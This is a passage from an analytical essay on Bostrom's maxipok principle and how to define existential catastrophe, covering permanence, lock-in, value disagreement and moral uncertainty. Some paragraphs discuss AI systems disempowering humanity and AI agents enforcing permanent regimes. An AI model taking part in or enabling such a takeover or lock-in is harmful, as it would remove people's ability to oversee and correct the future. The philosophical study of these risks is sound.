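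Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid the problem by using objective probabilities. The objective chance of recovery was already close to zero before anyone found out, so the discovery doesn't change it. But it is unclear which probabilities count as objective, since the same uprising may have different chances in physics, psychology and social science. Greaves finds that complication unhelpful and therefore uses evidential probabilities, the ones that the available evidence supports.

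### Life after the catastrophe

Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that if humanity enters such a regime and later loses its hope of escape, it has suffered two existential catastrophes. The second row of the table fits this description when *α* is 0.5. The takeover reduces expected value from 1 to 0.24, a loss of 76 percent, and losing hope of escape then reduces it to 0.05, a loss of 79 percent of what remained.

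If humanity escapes instead, expected value rises sharply. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. The origin of life was probably one, since the expected value of the planet's future may have risen greatly when life appeared. They call the chance of a eucatastrophe existential hope, and argue that people should seek eucatastrophes as well as avoid catastrophes.

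This is a problem for maxipok. If the takeover was already an existential catastrophe, even a successful rebellion followed by the best attainable future can't make the outcome OK. Followers of maxipok living under the regime would therefore have no reason to join the rebels.

Counting only catastrophes still to come helps when the chance of escape is 20 percent, because losing that chance would be a new catastrophe to avoid. It doesn't help when the chance is 1 percent, because losing it would lower expected value only from about 0.06 to 0.05. That is a 16 percent loss, too little to count as a new catastrophe. Escape would multiply expected value almost seventeenfold, but seeking eucatastrophes isn't part of maxipok.

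A defender of maxipok does better with another definition that Greaves considers reasonable, on which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's actual value. The takeover with the narrow escape hatch then has about a 99 percent chance of being a catastrophe, and a rebellion that raises the chance of escape from 1 to 2 percent doubles the probability of an OK outcome.

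This also removes an awkward jump in the chance of an OK outcome. Under the expected-value definition with *α* at 0.5, a takeover with a 48 percent chance of escape isn't a catastrophe, so humanity still has at least a 48 percent chance of an OK outcome. If the chance of escape is 46 percent, the takeover is a catastrophe, and the chance of an OK outcome falls to 0. If we instead judge by how events turn out, the chance falls only from 48 to 46 percent.

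The outcome-based definition has two odd consequences. Nobody can be certain at the time whether a takeover is an existential catastrophe. And because small acts affect which people are later born, helping someone across a road could lead to a permanent tyranny a century later, and would then itself count as an existential catastrophe. These consequences matter little to someone choosing between probabilities.

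If existential catastrophe includes permanent curtailment, the defense of maxipok works even when tyranny might not be permanent. Suppose humanity had a 91 percent chance of surviving under the watchful tyrants and, if it survived, a 30 percent chance of overthrowing them. The probability of an OK outcome would be 0.91 × 0.3, or about 27 percent, compared with 90 percent without the tyrants, so a follower of maxipok would still reject them.

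### Losses by small steps

Defining existential catastrophes as events that destroy a large fraction of expected value misses smaller permanent losses that together destroy most of it. Suppose humanity suffers ten permanent losses in a row, each of which takes 20 percent of whatever value remains. It ends up with 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, of what it had, which can leave it almost as badly off as a tyranny would. Yet no single loss comes near 50 percent, so none counts as an existential catastrophe even when *α* is 0.5. Convergence Analysis proposes calling smaller permanent losses "non-existential trajectory changes".

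Applying the test to each event separately makes the problem of repeated trades worse. When followers of maxipok gave up 5 percent of the future at a time to remove small risks of extinction, a threshold of 0.5 on the final outcome stopped them after thirteen trades. A test applied to each event never stops them, because it measures each loss against what the earlier losses left. If they were offered ten trades, each giving up 20 percent of the remaining future to remove a 1 percent risk of extinction, they would make all ten and end with a future worth 0.11. Refusing all ten would have given them a 90 percent chance of a future worth 1.

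A defender could treat the ten losses as one long event that destroys 89 percent of expected value and easily passes *α* = 0.5. Ord provides some precedent for this, since he applies the term "existential catastrophe" to slow processes such as climate change and dates the catastrophe to the point of no return. But ten separate decisions may have no such point. After three losses humanity has 51 percent of its original value, and after four it has 41 percent. The fourth loss crosses the halfway mark only because someone chose to measure from the beginning, and it removes no larger a share of the remaining value than the third did.

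A loss can also become permanent gradually. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes rulers who secure their position for a few decades, then for a few centuries, and decide along the way which values they want to preserve. There might be no sharp moment of lock-in, because the chance of escape would shrink a little at each stage, and perhaps no single stage would count as a permanent loss.

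Judging the final outcome avoids the problem, because a future worth 0.11 is drastically flawed however humanity reached it. This is a second reason to pair maxipok with the outcome-based definition, although that definition would also need to treat the whole sequence as the cause of the loss.

None of this by itself makes maxipok a rule of expected value maximization. Greaves's formula uses expected value to decide which events are catastrophes. Under maxipok, people then try to make those events less probable and ignore smaller losses. Forming the Strong World Government, for example, destroys only about 4 percent of expected value, so it isn't an existential catastrophe at either value of *α*. Expected value maximization counts that loss, but maxipok doesn't.

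### The view that everything else washes out

All of this assumes that some losses short of extinction could be permanent. History gives little support for that. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and conquest, rebellion or a change of leaders has eventually transformed every empire.

A tiny yearly chance of collapse is enough to end any regime on the timescales that matter here. If that chance is one in a thousand, a regime has about one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. Suppose the future lasts a billion years and its value is spread evenly across that time. The regime worth 0.05 would then destroy more than half of that value only if its yearly chance of falling were below about one in 700 million. To destroy more than 90 percent, the chance would have to be below about one in 9 billion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, a 2026 analysis of the ways AI could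 cause catastrophe, makes the general point that a claim of permanence needs more evidence than a claim of severe harm or long disruption.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher Christian Tarsney describes a model of this problem. Tarsney compares spending a million dollars on public health in the developing world, which would add 10,000 years of healthy life in expectation, with spending it on pandemic research that might prevent an existential catastrophe. The research has to make a lasting difference, but later events, which Tarsney calls exogenous nullifying events, may cancel it. The further ahead one looks, the more likely it is that such an event has occurred.

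MacAskill and Assadi define "persistence skepticism" as the view that the effects of everything except the extinction of human-originating civilization eventually disappear. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that this view supports the extinction-only rule, because if every tyranny passes, extinction is the only permanent loss and the wider definition adds nothing in practice. Some people might still take the view to support maxipok, since it leaves nothing to work on but catastrophe.

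The counterexamples would also lose their force. If the watchful tyrants fell after a thousand years, their rule would take up about a millionth of a billion-year future, and accepting it to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be well worth it. So critics of survival-first rules and defenders of the wider definition must both assume that some losses short of extinction would last.

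Persistence skepticism has an uncomfortable consequence for many people who work on existential risk. If AI systems killed or disempowered humanity, they would probably build their own civilization, which would have originated with humans. The extinction-only rule would therefore give no reason to prevent an AI takeover. Anyone who thinks the takeover would be bad in the long run has to judge that the AI civilization would be worse than a human one. MacAskill argues in his essay for Forethought that people who feel able to make that judgment have no strong reason to refuse similar comparisons between other futures, such as one dominated by the United States and one dominated by China.

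Human extinction may also be a less permanent loss than it looks, because another civilization could replace ours. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilization on Earth. Even if none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at around 50 percent. If such successors would do as well as humanity, preventing human extinction could be worth about 75 percent less than it seems. A permanent tyranny that kept those successors out would be worse than extinction.

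*The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* goes further than other skeptics, arguing that nobody can justifiably believe that even human extinction is more likely to have bad consequences than good ones a billion years from now. It adds that the chance of good consequences would be negligible anyway, because uncertainties compound over time. This position is more consistent than treating extinction as the sole exception, but it undermines every survival-first rule, including the extinction-only rule.

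### How a lock-in could last

The usual reply is that the forces that brought down past regimes could stop operating. For some time, this idea was thinly defended. The Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* describes the blog's earlier treatment as "pretty hand-wavy" and lacking an in-depth technical report. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman offer a much fuller argument. They assume that people have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and ask whether an institution could then pursue fixed goals for millions of years.

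Such an institution would first have to preserve its goals. Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what the founders would have thought about new problems. An AI system could store the founders' views in far greater detail, or perhaps preserve entire minds. Digital error correction would protect these records from small faults, and copies in many places would protect them from local disasters.

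The institution would also need loyal agents. Human officials die, want things for themselves and sometimes join coups. AI systems designed to serve the institution could replace them, if people learn how to reliably give such systems the intended goals. The systems might still change as they learned from experience, so the institution could restart an original copy and ask it to check the others, or have many copies vote. In the most conservative version, the institution could forbid philosophical inquiry and halt technological progress to keep new ideas from changing its values.

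Finally, the institution would have to withstand its enemies and natural disasters. With overwhelming military and economic power, it could watch for anyone building dangerous weapons or a rival state. Energy sources that don't depend on sunlight would let it survive the aftermath of a supervolcanic eruption, the disaster that ended the regime in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's Example A.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, which even a completely stagnant one could achieve. Lasting much longer would require leaving Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable, so a regime that stopped technological progress too early would not survive. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless aliens interfere. They admit that they cannot identify and exclude every way in which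 an AI system's values might drift. Their claims are mostly about what is feasible, so they don't show that anyone will build an institution that lasts this long.

One reason to expect stability reverses the argument from nullifying events. If a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, then given enough time it will almost certainly enter one. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, whose path is unpredictable until it settles into a slot. We would expect a long record of upheaval before a society enters such a state, so that record is weak evidence that upheaval will continue.

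A regime can become nearly permanent without being unbreakable from the start. MacAskill describes rulers who are very likely to hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". At that rate, 27 periods would cover a billion years. If the rulers had a 90 percent chance of getting through each period, they would have only about a 6 percent chance of getting through all of them. With a 99 percent chance for each period, they would have about a 76 percent chance. So the mechanism can produce something close to permanence, but only if the rulers' hold on power is very secure at nearly every stage.

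Space settlement could lock in the future even without a world government. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that a group holding a star system might be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker. Targets are hard to hit across light-years, and defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy the resources the attacker wants. Whoever first acquired a star system could then keep it indefinitely, along with their values and form of government. On Earth, defensive advantages such as castles and trench warfare have always been temporary. An advantage in space could last only if it survived the invention of all the major technologies.

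MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Their estimate is hard to check, but the mechanisms are plausible enough that it isn't safe to assume every regime would eventually end, and a defender of the wider definition can reasonably treat permanent tyranny as a real danger. The same mechanisms would preserve milder flaws equally well. AI systems that could enforce a dictator's constitution for millions of years could also enforce a decent constitution with one bad clause, and an unfair division of the stars could last as long as a tyranny.

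## Whose values decide what counts as a loss

Nobody can call a permanent constitution flawed without some idea of what would have been better. Bostrom needs such an idea for two of his four classes of existential catastrophe, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. The first has to be "dismally" flawed and the second has to spoil good prospects, and judging either requires a theory of value. He defines the other two, human extinction and permanent stagnation, descriptively, by whether humanity dies out or gets stuck before it reaches technological maturity. Someone with no views on ethics could in principle tell whether either had happened.

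The defense of maxipok relies mostly on the evaluative half. The watchful tyrants' future is a catastrophe because it is worth only 0.01. If the tyrants kept their subjects happy, some theories of value would rate that future much higher, and a follower of maxipok who held one of those theories might welcome the tyrants.

### A billion contented years on Earth

Suppose humanity stays on Earth for the next billion years, with about a billion people alive at any time, all of them free and contented.

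Bostrom's 2013 paper puts the number of people in such a future at about 10¹⁶. (A billion people for a billion years makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years.) For a civilization that spread across the reachable universe and ran its minds on computers, his lower estimate is 10⁵² lives. On a total view, the value of a future is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives in it. If all these lives are equally good, the Earth-bound future is worth

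10¹⁶ / 10⁵² = 10⁻³⁶

of what humanity could have had. Making every life on Earth a million times better would raise this only to 10⁻³⁰. Leaving out computer minds doesn't rescue the Earth-bound future either. Bostrom's lower estimate for biological humans alone is 10³⁴ years of life, or about 10³² lives, so Earth's share would still be only 10⁻¹⁶. On the total view, this future is a failure at any threshold anyone would propose.

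Yet nothing is wrong with anybody's life in this scenario. The forum post *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* discusses collapses that would leave humanity stuck on Earth. It attributes most of the loss to dying out sooner than a spacefaring civilization would, and little to a lower quality of life in the meantime. The loss consists of people who never exist, whether for lack of time or lack of room. On Bostrom's figures, the lack of room matters at least as much as the lack of time, since the Virgo Supercluster could hold 10¹⁴ times as many people at once as Earth does in this scenario.

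Other theories of value give very different answers. Someone who judges a future by how well the average person lives would value the Earth-bound future at 1, as long as life among the stars would be no better. Someone else may think that extra lives add less and less value, up to a ceiling. If a future with *n* good lives is worth *n* / (*n* + 10¹⁴), the Earth-bound future is worth about 0.99. This holds only if value nears the ceiling early, because replacing 10¹⁴ with 10²⁰ cuts the result to about 0.0001. Someone who cares most about whether people run their own lives might value the Earth-bound future at 0.95, subtracting a little for the variety that space would have offered.

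Bostrom's classes count these people's future as permanent stagnation if they stay on Earth because their technology stopped improving, whatever anyone thinks of that future. If they reach technological maturity and choose to stay, their future is a catastrophe only if the choice was dismal. Two civilizations whose citizens live in much the same way could therefore fall under different tests, one descriptive and one based on values. Bostrom's general definition refers to *desirable* development, so someone who sees nothing desirable in further technology could deny that the first civilization had lost anything. But they would then be using a value judgment to overrule the descriptive test.

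### One rule, two verdicts

The contented empire is a hypothetical permanent world regime that settles other star systems and fills them with 10⁵² people. It designs these people to be happy, as MacAskill fears future dictators might design their subjects to be loyal. The empire's people cannot choose their work, beliefs or government.

Suppose humanity faces a 10 percent risk of extinction. If it survives, it will become a free civilization among the stars, worth 1 on every theory. It could instead remove the risk by locking itself into either the Earth-bound future or the contented empire. The table shows what two followers of maxipok would do if both used a threshold of 0.5, where one holds the total view and counts only well-being and the other cares most about freedom.

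| Future offered | Value on the total view | Choice on the total view | Value on the freedom view | Choice on the freedom view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, contented and Earth-bound | 10⁻³⁶ | Refuse | 0.95 | Accept |
| Contented empire | 0.95 | Accept | 0.05 | Refuse |

These two people follow the same rule and agree about every fact and probability, but each is working toward something the other considers an existential catastrophe. The believer in the total view would reject the Earth-bound future even if the risk of extinction were 99 percent.

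Someone who maximized expected value would make the same four choices, because refusing is worth 0.9 on both theories, so the problem isn't specific to maxipok. But the example shows that people who fear survival-first rules will sacrifice liberty can rely on the wider definition only when those applying the rule already think that a future without liberty has lost most of its value.

### Temporary tyrannies and past wrongs

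The definition excludes some losses even when everyone agrees about values. Suppose a world dictatorship would slightly lower the risk of extinction, but would last for a century and kill a hundred million people before humanity recovered completely. Like a tyranny that falls after a thousand years, it would take up too little of a billion-year future for the outcome to count as an existential catastrophe, so followers of maxipok must support it. Someone who maximized expected value would also support it unless the reduction in risk was tiny.

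Changing the theory of value is unlikely to help here. Such a theory ranks outcomes, but many people believe that nobody may do certain things to others, even to bring about a better outcome. A defender could count the hundred million killings as part of the outcome and give them great weight. But the killings would have to outweigh a sizable share of a billion years of other people's lives before the future stopped being OK. Even if they did, the requirement of permanence would exclude them, as it excludes the victims of the sadist in Greaves's example. Death is permanent for the victims, but the definition concerns humanity's prospects, which recover.

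In *Calamity Theory* (2021), Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object that genocide fits the wording of Bostrom's definition. The objection has some force because a completed genocide is permanent and destroys everything its victims could have become. Bostrom can answer that he means the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life as a whole, and that his 2002 grid lists genocide as a local harm. That answers the objection about wording but raises a harder one. If other people's descendants eventually replace the missing population, someone who holds the total view may conclude that the genocide barely reduced the value of the long-term future. Someone who thinks humanity's potential includes the survival of its particular peoples would disagree, and the definition doesn't settle who is right.

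### The charge of hidden values

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that Bostrom's definition puts a nuclear war that soon kills everyone in the same category as a billion sustainable and equitable years without major technological progress, a future much like the Earth-bound one. They doubt that many people would regard these outcomes as equivalent.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp trace this definition of existential catastrophe to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three positions. Transhumanists see value in exploring posthuman ways of living. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being. Strong longtermists hold that, in some situations, people ought to choose whatever has the best effects on the far future.

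Cremer and Kemp cite two surveys to show that few people share this outlook. In one, 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. The other, from 2007, covered 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent of whom were men. Neither figure shows how most people would judge the Earth-bound future. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular theory can be true, but they argue that it is risky and undemocratic to base decisions about everyone's future on one unrepresentative view.

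Cremer and Kemp overstate how strict Bostrom's classification is when they write that it counts anything short of the full exploitation of available matter as failure. Technological maturity concerns what a civilization is able to do, and the word "dismally" in his classification excludes small shortfalls. But their description is roughly right for readers who hold a total view, on which an unsettled galaxy is a huge shortfall.

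Ord's definition mentions neither technology nor maturity, and he deliberately leaves open what humanity's potential consists of. Cremer and Kemp think this is worse in one respect, because writers who use a vague word like "potential" can bring in their values without noticing, whereas Bostrom states his commitments openly, so readers can reject them. They note that *The Precipice* ends with an admiring vision of expansion into space. It also counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and Cremer and Kemp find no explanation of why farming, cities or states would bring humanity closer to its potential. Losing these might not matter to someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality.

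A defender can partly answer this by pointing out that people without science or industry could do nothing about an approaching asteroid, so even someone indifferent to technology has a reason to avoid that fate. But this reason depends on the risk of extinction, and doesn't show that a long human future without industry would itself be a failure.

The disagreement also matters for policy. In his "vulnerable world hypothesis", Bostrom argues that preventing some catastrophes may require extreme surveillance and policing everywhere. Cremer and Kemp warn that an authoritarian state could take over such a system, which they describe as something "some may find appealing and others appalling." Followers of maxipok can add the probability of a takeover to their total risk, but they may still disagree about how bad permanent surveillance would be if nobody abused it. With a threshold of 0.5, a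 follower who thinks it would reduce the future's value by 5 percent will count it as a safe future, while one who thinks it would reduce that value by 60 percent will count it as a catastrophe.

### Definitions without value judgments

One possible remedy is to define existential catastrophe in descriptive terms, without evaluative concepts. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves in correspondence that this might have advantages. Scientists often avoid evaluative language, and people with different values could share a descriptive definition.

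Greaves doubts that choosing a descriptive definition over an evaluative one would help much with disagreement, and sees no clear advantage in either. People who share a descriptive definition agree on which events are existential catastrophes but argue about how bad they are, while people who share an evaluative definition agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but argue about which events qualify.

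The difference is larger for followers of maxipok, who must try to prevent whatever is in the category. If a descriptive definition included "never settles space", a follower who thought an Earth-bound future nearly ideal would have to work against that future, whereas under an evaluative definition they could work toward it.

Greaves finds that the only purely descriptive definitions in use are those based on premature extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) recommends that "existential risk" primarily mean the risk of human extinction, because writers on AI often use "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" interchangeably. Cremer and Kemp also suggest that some scholars may prefer to study extinction alone, and would separate that research from the ethics of what kinds of society are worth having. This is sensible advice for people estimating risks.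 But a follower of maxipok who defined catastrophe this way would return to the extinction-only rule and have to accept the watchful tyrants. A defender of maxipok therefore can't answer Cremer and Kemp by adopting a neutral definition of this kind without giving up the reply to the original counterexamples.

A longer descriptive list might work better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* treats irreversible collapse, permanent human disempowerment and extinction as separate endpoints that need not share a scale. If the list includes disempowerment, the contented empire would be a catastrophe no matter how happy its subjects were. But somebody has to decide what goes on the list. Greaves notes that people who replace evaluative words with descriptive ones rely on their own beliefs about which cases matter, and others may think they have picked the wrong cases.

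An evaluative definition doesn't work for every theory either. Greaves measures losses against the badness of extinction, and acknowledges that this works only if extinction would be enormously bad. Some people deny that it would be, for instance because they think humanity's harm to other animals outweighs the good in human lives. Suppose they expect the future to be worth −1, with extinction still at 0. With *α* at 0.5, Greaves's formula counts an event as an existential catastrophe if the loss is greater than 0.5 × (−1 − 0), or −0.5. An event that changes nothing has a loss of 0, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. Extinction has a loss of −1, so it doesn't count. Greaves says that people with such views would need a different yardstick, and leaves open what it should be.

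### What nobody disputes

Bostrom responds to the problem of disagreement by arguing that some futures would be disasters on any reasonable view. If a regime kept everyone miserable and enslaved forever, a believer in the total view and a believer in freedom would both call it a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp similarly grant that almost nobody would want to live through a nuclear winter. They suggest that scholars might begin by describing dystopias that most theories of value reject, since that is easier than agreeing on humanity's potential.

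People can agree about the central cases, such as a cruel version of the watchful tyrants, but followers of maxipok also have to classify the disputed futures. If only undisputed catastrophes count, the contented empire doesn't count, because believers in the total view approve of it. Followers of maxipok would then accept the empire to remove even a 1 percent risk of extinction, so this definition leaves freedom less protected. If a future instead counts as a catastrophe whenever it is unacceptable under some credible theory, the definition rules out the empire, but also the Earth-bound future. If the views on which human survival does more harm than good are credible too, it may rule out every future in which people survive.

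### Moral uncertainty and keeping options open

Bostrom's more promising reply is that our present understanding of value may be confused, and that we may not yet be able to imagine the best things humanity could achieve. If so, it is very important to preserve and improve people's ability to recognize what is valuable and steer the future accordingly. An existential catastrophe destroys that ability. Option value, the value of being able to choose later with better information, therefore gives people a reason to avoid extinction and permanent tyranny even before they have settled on a theory of value.

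An example shows how far this can protect freedom. Suppose a follower of maxipok has confidence *p* in the total view and 1 − *p* in the freedom view, and treats this doubt like any other uncertainty. The free future among the stars is OK on both theories, so without a lock-in the chance of an OK outcome is 90 percent. The contented empire is OK only if the total view is right, which has probability *p*, and the Earth-bound future is OK only if the freedom view is right, which has probability 1 − *p*. A follower whose confidence in the total view is between 10 and 90 percent will therefore refuse both lock-ins. If the risk of extinction is only 1 percent rather than 10, even a follower who is 98 percent sure of the total view will refuse the empire.

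This strengthens the defense, because even people who lean strongly toward the total view would protect liberty as long as they had some doubt about it. The effect weakens as the risk of extinction rises. At a 60 percent risk, anyone more than 40 percent confident in the total view would accept the empire.

The result also depends on counting each theory's verdict as either OK or not OK. If people instead add up value in lives across theories, the total view can outweigh the others. Even at 1 percent confidence, 10⁵² lives add 10⁵⁰ to the sum, far more than a theory on which 10¹⁶ free lives are nearly all that matters could add. Cremer and Kemp point out that the usual methods for handling moral uncertainty tend to favor total utilitarianism in this way once people assume large future populations. Putting every theory on a scale from 0 to 1 avoids the problem, but that is also a choice about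 how much each theory should count.

To keep options open, Ord proposes that humanity first reach "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low, and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that this order is wrong, because people have to know what their potential is before they can tell what threatens it. The objection doesn't hold for extinction or for regimes that forbid all further discussion, since both plainly prevent the reflection. It is more convincing in disputed cases such as a permanent ban on space settlement, which looks like an existential risk to someone who wants to settle the stars and like existential security to someone who fears the technology.

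Keeping every option open is also impossible, and nobody wants to preserve the option of a dystopia. Cremer and Kemp conclude that people must decide which futures are worth preserving before any Long Reflection begins. They also ask who would decide when Ord writes that "we" will have time to think. A small group that held power while everyone else reflected might not give it up afterward.

Options are worth keeping only if people later use them well. In the example, the free future was certain to be OK if humanity survived. If free people would waste that future half the time, the chance of an OK outcome without a lock-in falls from 90 to 45 percent. Someone 50 percent confident in the total view would then choose the empire after all.

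The argument from option value protects freedom mainly as a means. To find out what is valuable, people need to be able to inquire, disagree and change course. If they ever became certain of the answer, the argument would give them no reason to resist a regime that put that answer into effect and banned further discussion.

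## When the rule becomes expected value maximization

To apply maxipok with the wider definition, people have to decide how large a loss must be, how likely it must be to last, and whose values count. By then they have done much of the work of estimating how good each future would be. Critics can therefore charge that the wider definition protects maxipok from counterexamples only by emptying it of content. The charge combines three complaints:

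1. Maxipok forbids nothing, because its defenders can reclassify outcomes until the rule allows whatever they already favored.
2. Maxipok gives the same verdicts as expected value maximization.
3. Maxipok gives no verdict until someone has worked out the expected value of every option, and by then nobody needs it.

One of these complaints can be true while another is false. A rule that always agrees with expected value maximization still forbids every option that is worse in expectation than some alternative. Agreement also isn't a fault in itself. If every possible future were worth either 0 or 1, the probability of an OK outcome would equal expected value. Maxipok would then always pick the option with the highest expected value, and its followers would need to estimate only one probability for each option. Agreement makes a rule pointless only if people also have to calculate expected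 value before they can use it.

With a fixed threshold of 0.5, maxipok forbids some choices. Its followers must turn down the watchful tyrants and must not vote against the Strong World Government. The second verdict is wrong, but a rule with no content could not have produced it, so critics who use the world government as a counterexample can't also say that this version of maxipok is empty.

### Beckstead's proposal and Bostrom's reply

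The worry that repairs to maxipok would leave it without content goes back to an exchange in 2013. The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013) that Bostrom's case for reducing existential risk supports something broader.

Beckstead distinguishes three ways of doing good. Curing a child's blindness has proximate benefits, which are fairly predictable and soon felt. It may also speed up development slightly, for example by helping the economy grow. The third way is to cause a trajectory change, a lasting change in how well the long-term future goes. Thomas Edison mostly sped up development, because someone else would have invented the light bulb later. The men who wrote the US Constitution changed the trajectory, because they could easily have written a different document and later generations have found theirs hard to alter. Preventing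 an existential catastrophe is an extreme trajectory change, while losing a much-loved species of dolphin would be a far smaller one.

Beckstead reconstructs the astronomical-waste argument as follows. The expected value of the future is enormous, so maximizing humanity's long-term potential matters most. Some actions reduce existential risk by a meaningful amount, so the best choice depends primarily on the effects on existential risk. Beckstead thinks this conclusion goes too far, because Bostrom gives reasons to rank existential risk above proximate benefits and faster development, but none to rank it above other trajectory changes. He would therefore replace "reduce existential risk" with "change our development trajectory" in the closing steps. He calls the result strictly more plausible, though less focused.

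Beckstead grants that preventing extinction would do more good than improving social norms in a way that makes the future one millionth better. But the better use of effort also depends on how hard each problem is and how many people already work on it. If survival is nearly certain, a sure improvement of one millionth is worth about as much as cutting the risk of extinction by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point. It is an open question which of these a given sum of money could more easily achieve.

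Beckstead sent the post to Bostrom before publishing it and included his reply underneath. Bostrom wrote that philosophers can make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until they reach something like "maximize expected good" and "perfect sterility". He argued that to find a fruitful principle, they have to look at the world as well as at their concepts.

Bostrom then points out that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, because the term covers permanent lock-in to a "radically suboptimal state". He considers the concept more useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If many equally plausible futures vary continuously in quality, it is less useful, and people need "a more complicated calculation". He also admits that the simple concept leaves out some considerations, such as the special importance of avoiding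 futures with negative value, and gradual differences in global values and coordination that could persist into the long-term outcome.

Beckstead and Bostrom disagreed less than it first appeared. Beckstead thought his argument favored broad efforts, such as better education and political institutions, because nobody can predict most small trajectory changes. Bostrom replied that maxipok doesn't favor direct measures like asteroid defense over indirect ones, and Beckstead added a note to the post saying so. They also agreed that a great deal depends on how widely the possible long-run futures vary. But Beckstead maintained that the astronomical-waste argument alone doesn't justify prioritizing existential risk over other trajectory changes unless we are highly confident that surviving civilizations converge on something close to the best outcome.

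Beckstead has the stronger argument. Counting radical lock-ins as catastrophes doesn't cover the milder trajectory changes he had in mind. To cover those, Bostrom would have to drop the word "radically", which would bring his principle closer to the sterile one he warns against. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom explains that flawed realization is an existential catastrophe because persistent inefficiencies add up to a very large loss over an astronomically long future. He adds that a temporary dip in welfare might be well worth it for a "slightly more efficient" long-term result. This reasoning applies to a permanent loss of 5 percent as well as to one of 95 percent, so it gives him some reason to drop the word.

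Beckstead's own principle is still substantive, though, because it puts trajectory changes ahead of proximate benefits and faster growth, and that could turn out to be a mistake. People can therefore weaken maxipok a good deal before it becomes "maximize expected good".

### Weighting catastrophes by the value they destroy

One way to cover milder losses is to let existential catastrophe come in degrees. Give a future worth *v* a loss of 1 − *v*, so that extinction has a loss of 1, the watchful tyrants' future a loss of 0.99 and the Strong World Government's future a loss of 0.05. Followers of this graded rule choose the option with the lowest expected loss. For an option that leads to futures worth *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the expected loss is

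*p*₁(1 − *v*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *v*₂) + … = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + …) − (*p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + …).

The probabilities add up to 1, and the last bracket is the option's expected value, so expected loss is 1 minus expected value. The option with the lowest expected loss therefore always has the highest expected value.

The graded rule gives the right answer in all the earlier cases. The expected loss is 0.05 with the Strong World Government and 0.01 without it, so followers vote against it. If the risk of extinction without the government is 60 percent, the expected loss without it rises to 0.60, and they vote in favor. A future worth −5 has a loss of 6, so a 9 percent chance of it (an expected loss of 0.54) is worse than a 10 percent chance of extinction (0.10).

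But the term "existential catastrophe" no longer distinguishes some futures from others, because even permanently denying people one public holiday a year counts as an existential catastrophe with a tiny weight.

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives a precise version of maxipok, the claim that in the decisions with the highest long-term stakes, any action that is near-best in overall impact is also close to near-best in existential impact. As an illustration, MacAskill and Assadi suggest that "near-best" could mean 90 percent of the greatest possible impact and "close to near-best" 88 percent.

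This claim can be false. Suppose humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving into a future worth 0.8, and can carry out only one of two projects. A safety project would raise the chance of survival to 91 percent, and a reform project would raise the value of the surviving future to 0.81. Expected value is 0.720 now, and would be 0.728 with the safety project and 0.729 with the reform. The reform is the better choice, but on the ordinary definition it has no existential impact. On the graded definition, the reform reduces existential loss by exactly as much as it raises expected value. Existential impact and overall impact are then the same quantity, so the claim is true whatever the world is like.

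Defenders could grade only the futures worth less than 0.5 and give every OK future a loss of 0. This fixes the case of the future worth −5. It also fixes the case in which followers refused a guaranteed future worth 0.45 and accepted a 60 percent risk of extinction, because a loss of 0.55 is smaller than an expected loss of 0.60. Followers would still vote for the Strong World Government, whose 5 percent loss doesn't count. This rule remains distinct from expected value maximization because it ignores all differences between OK futures, but it still makes mistakes for the same reason.

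### An uncertain threshold

A defender might instead admit to not knowing where "drastic" begins. Greaves describes the cutoff as "vague or arbitrary" and considers this desirable, because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. Treat the threshold as an uncertain number *T*, and let *F*(*v*) be the probability that *T* is no higher than *v*. (*F* is the cumulative distribution of *T*.)

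1. A future worth *v* is OK if *T* is no higher than *v*, which has probability *F*(*v*).
2. Assume that *T* is independent of the outcome, so that learning which future came about would reveal nothing about *T*. If an option leads to a future worth *v* with probability *p*, the probability that this future comes about and is OK is *p* × *F*(*v*).
3. Adding these up over all the option's possible futures gives the total probability of an OK outcome: *P*(*V* ≥ *T*) = *p*₁*F*(*v*₁) + *p*₂*F*(*v*₂) + … = *E*[*F*(*V*)], where *V* is the value of whichever future comes about.
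4. If *T* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, *F*(*v*) equals *v*, and the probability of an OK outcome equals expected value.

Step three turns maxipok into an expected utility rule. People who follow such a rule convert the value of each outcome into a utility, here using *F*, and then choose the option with the highest average utility. The rule becomes plain expected value maximization only at step four, which makes the conversion trivial.

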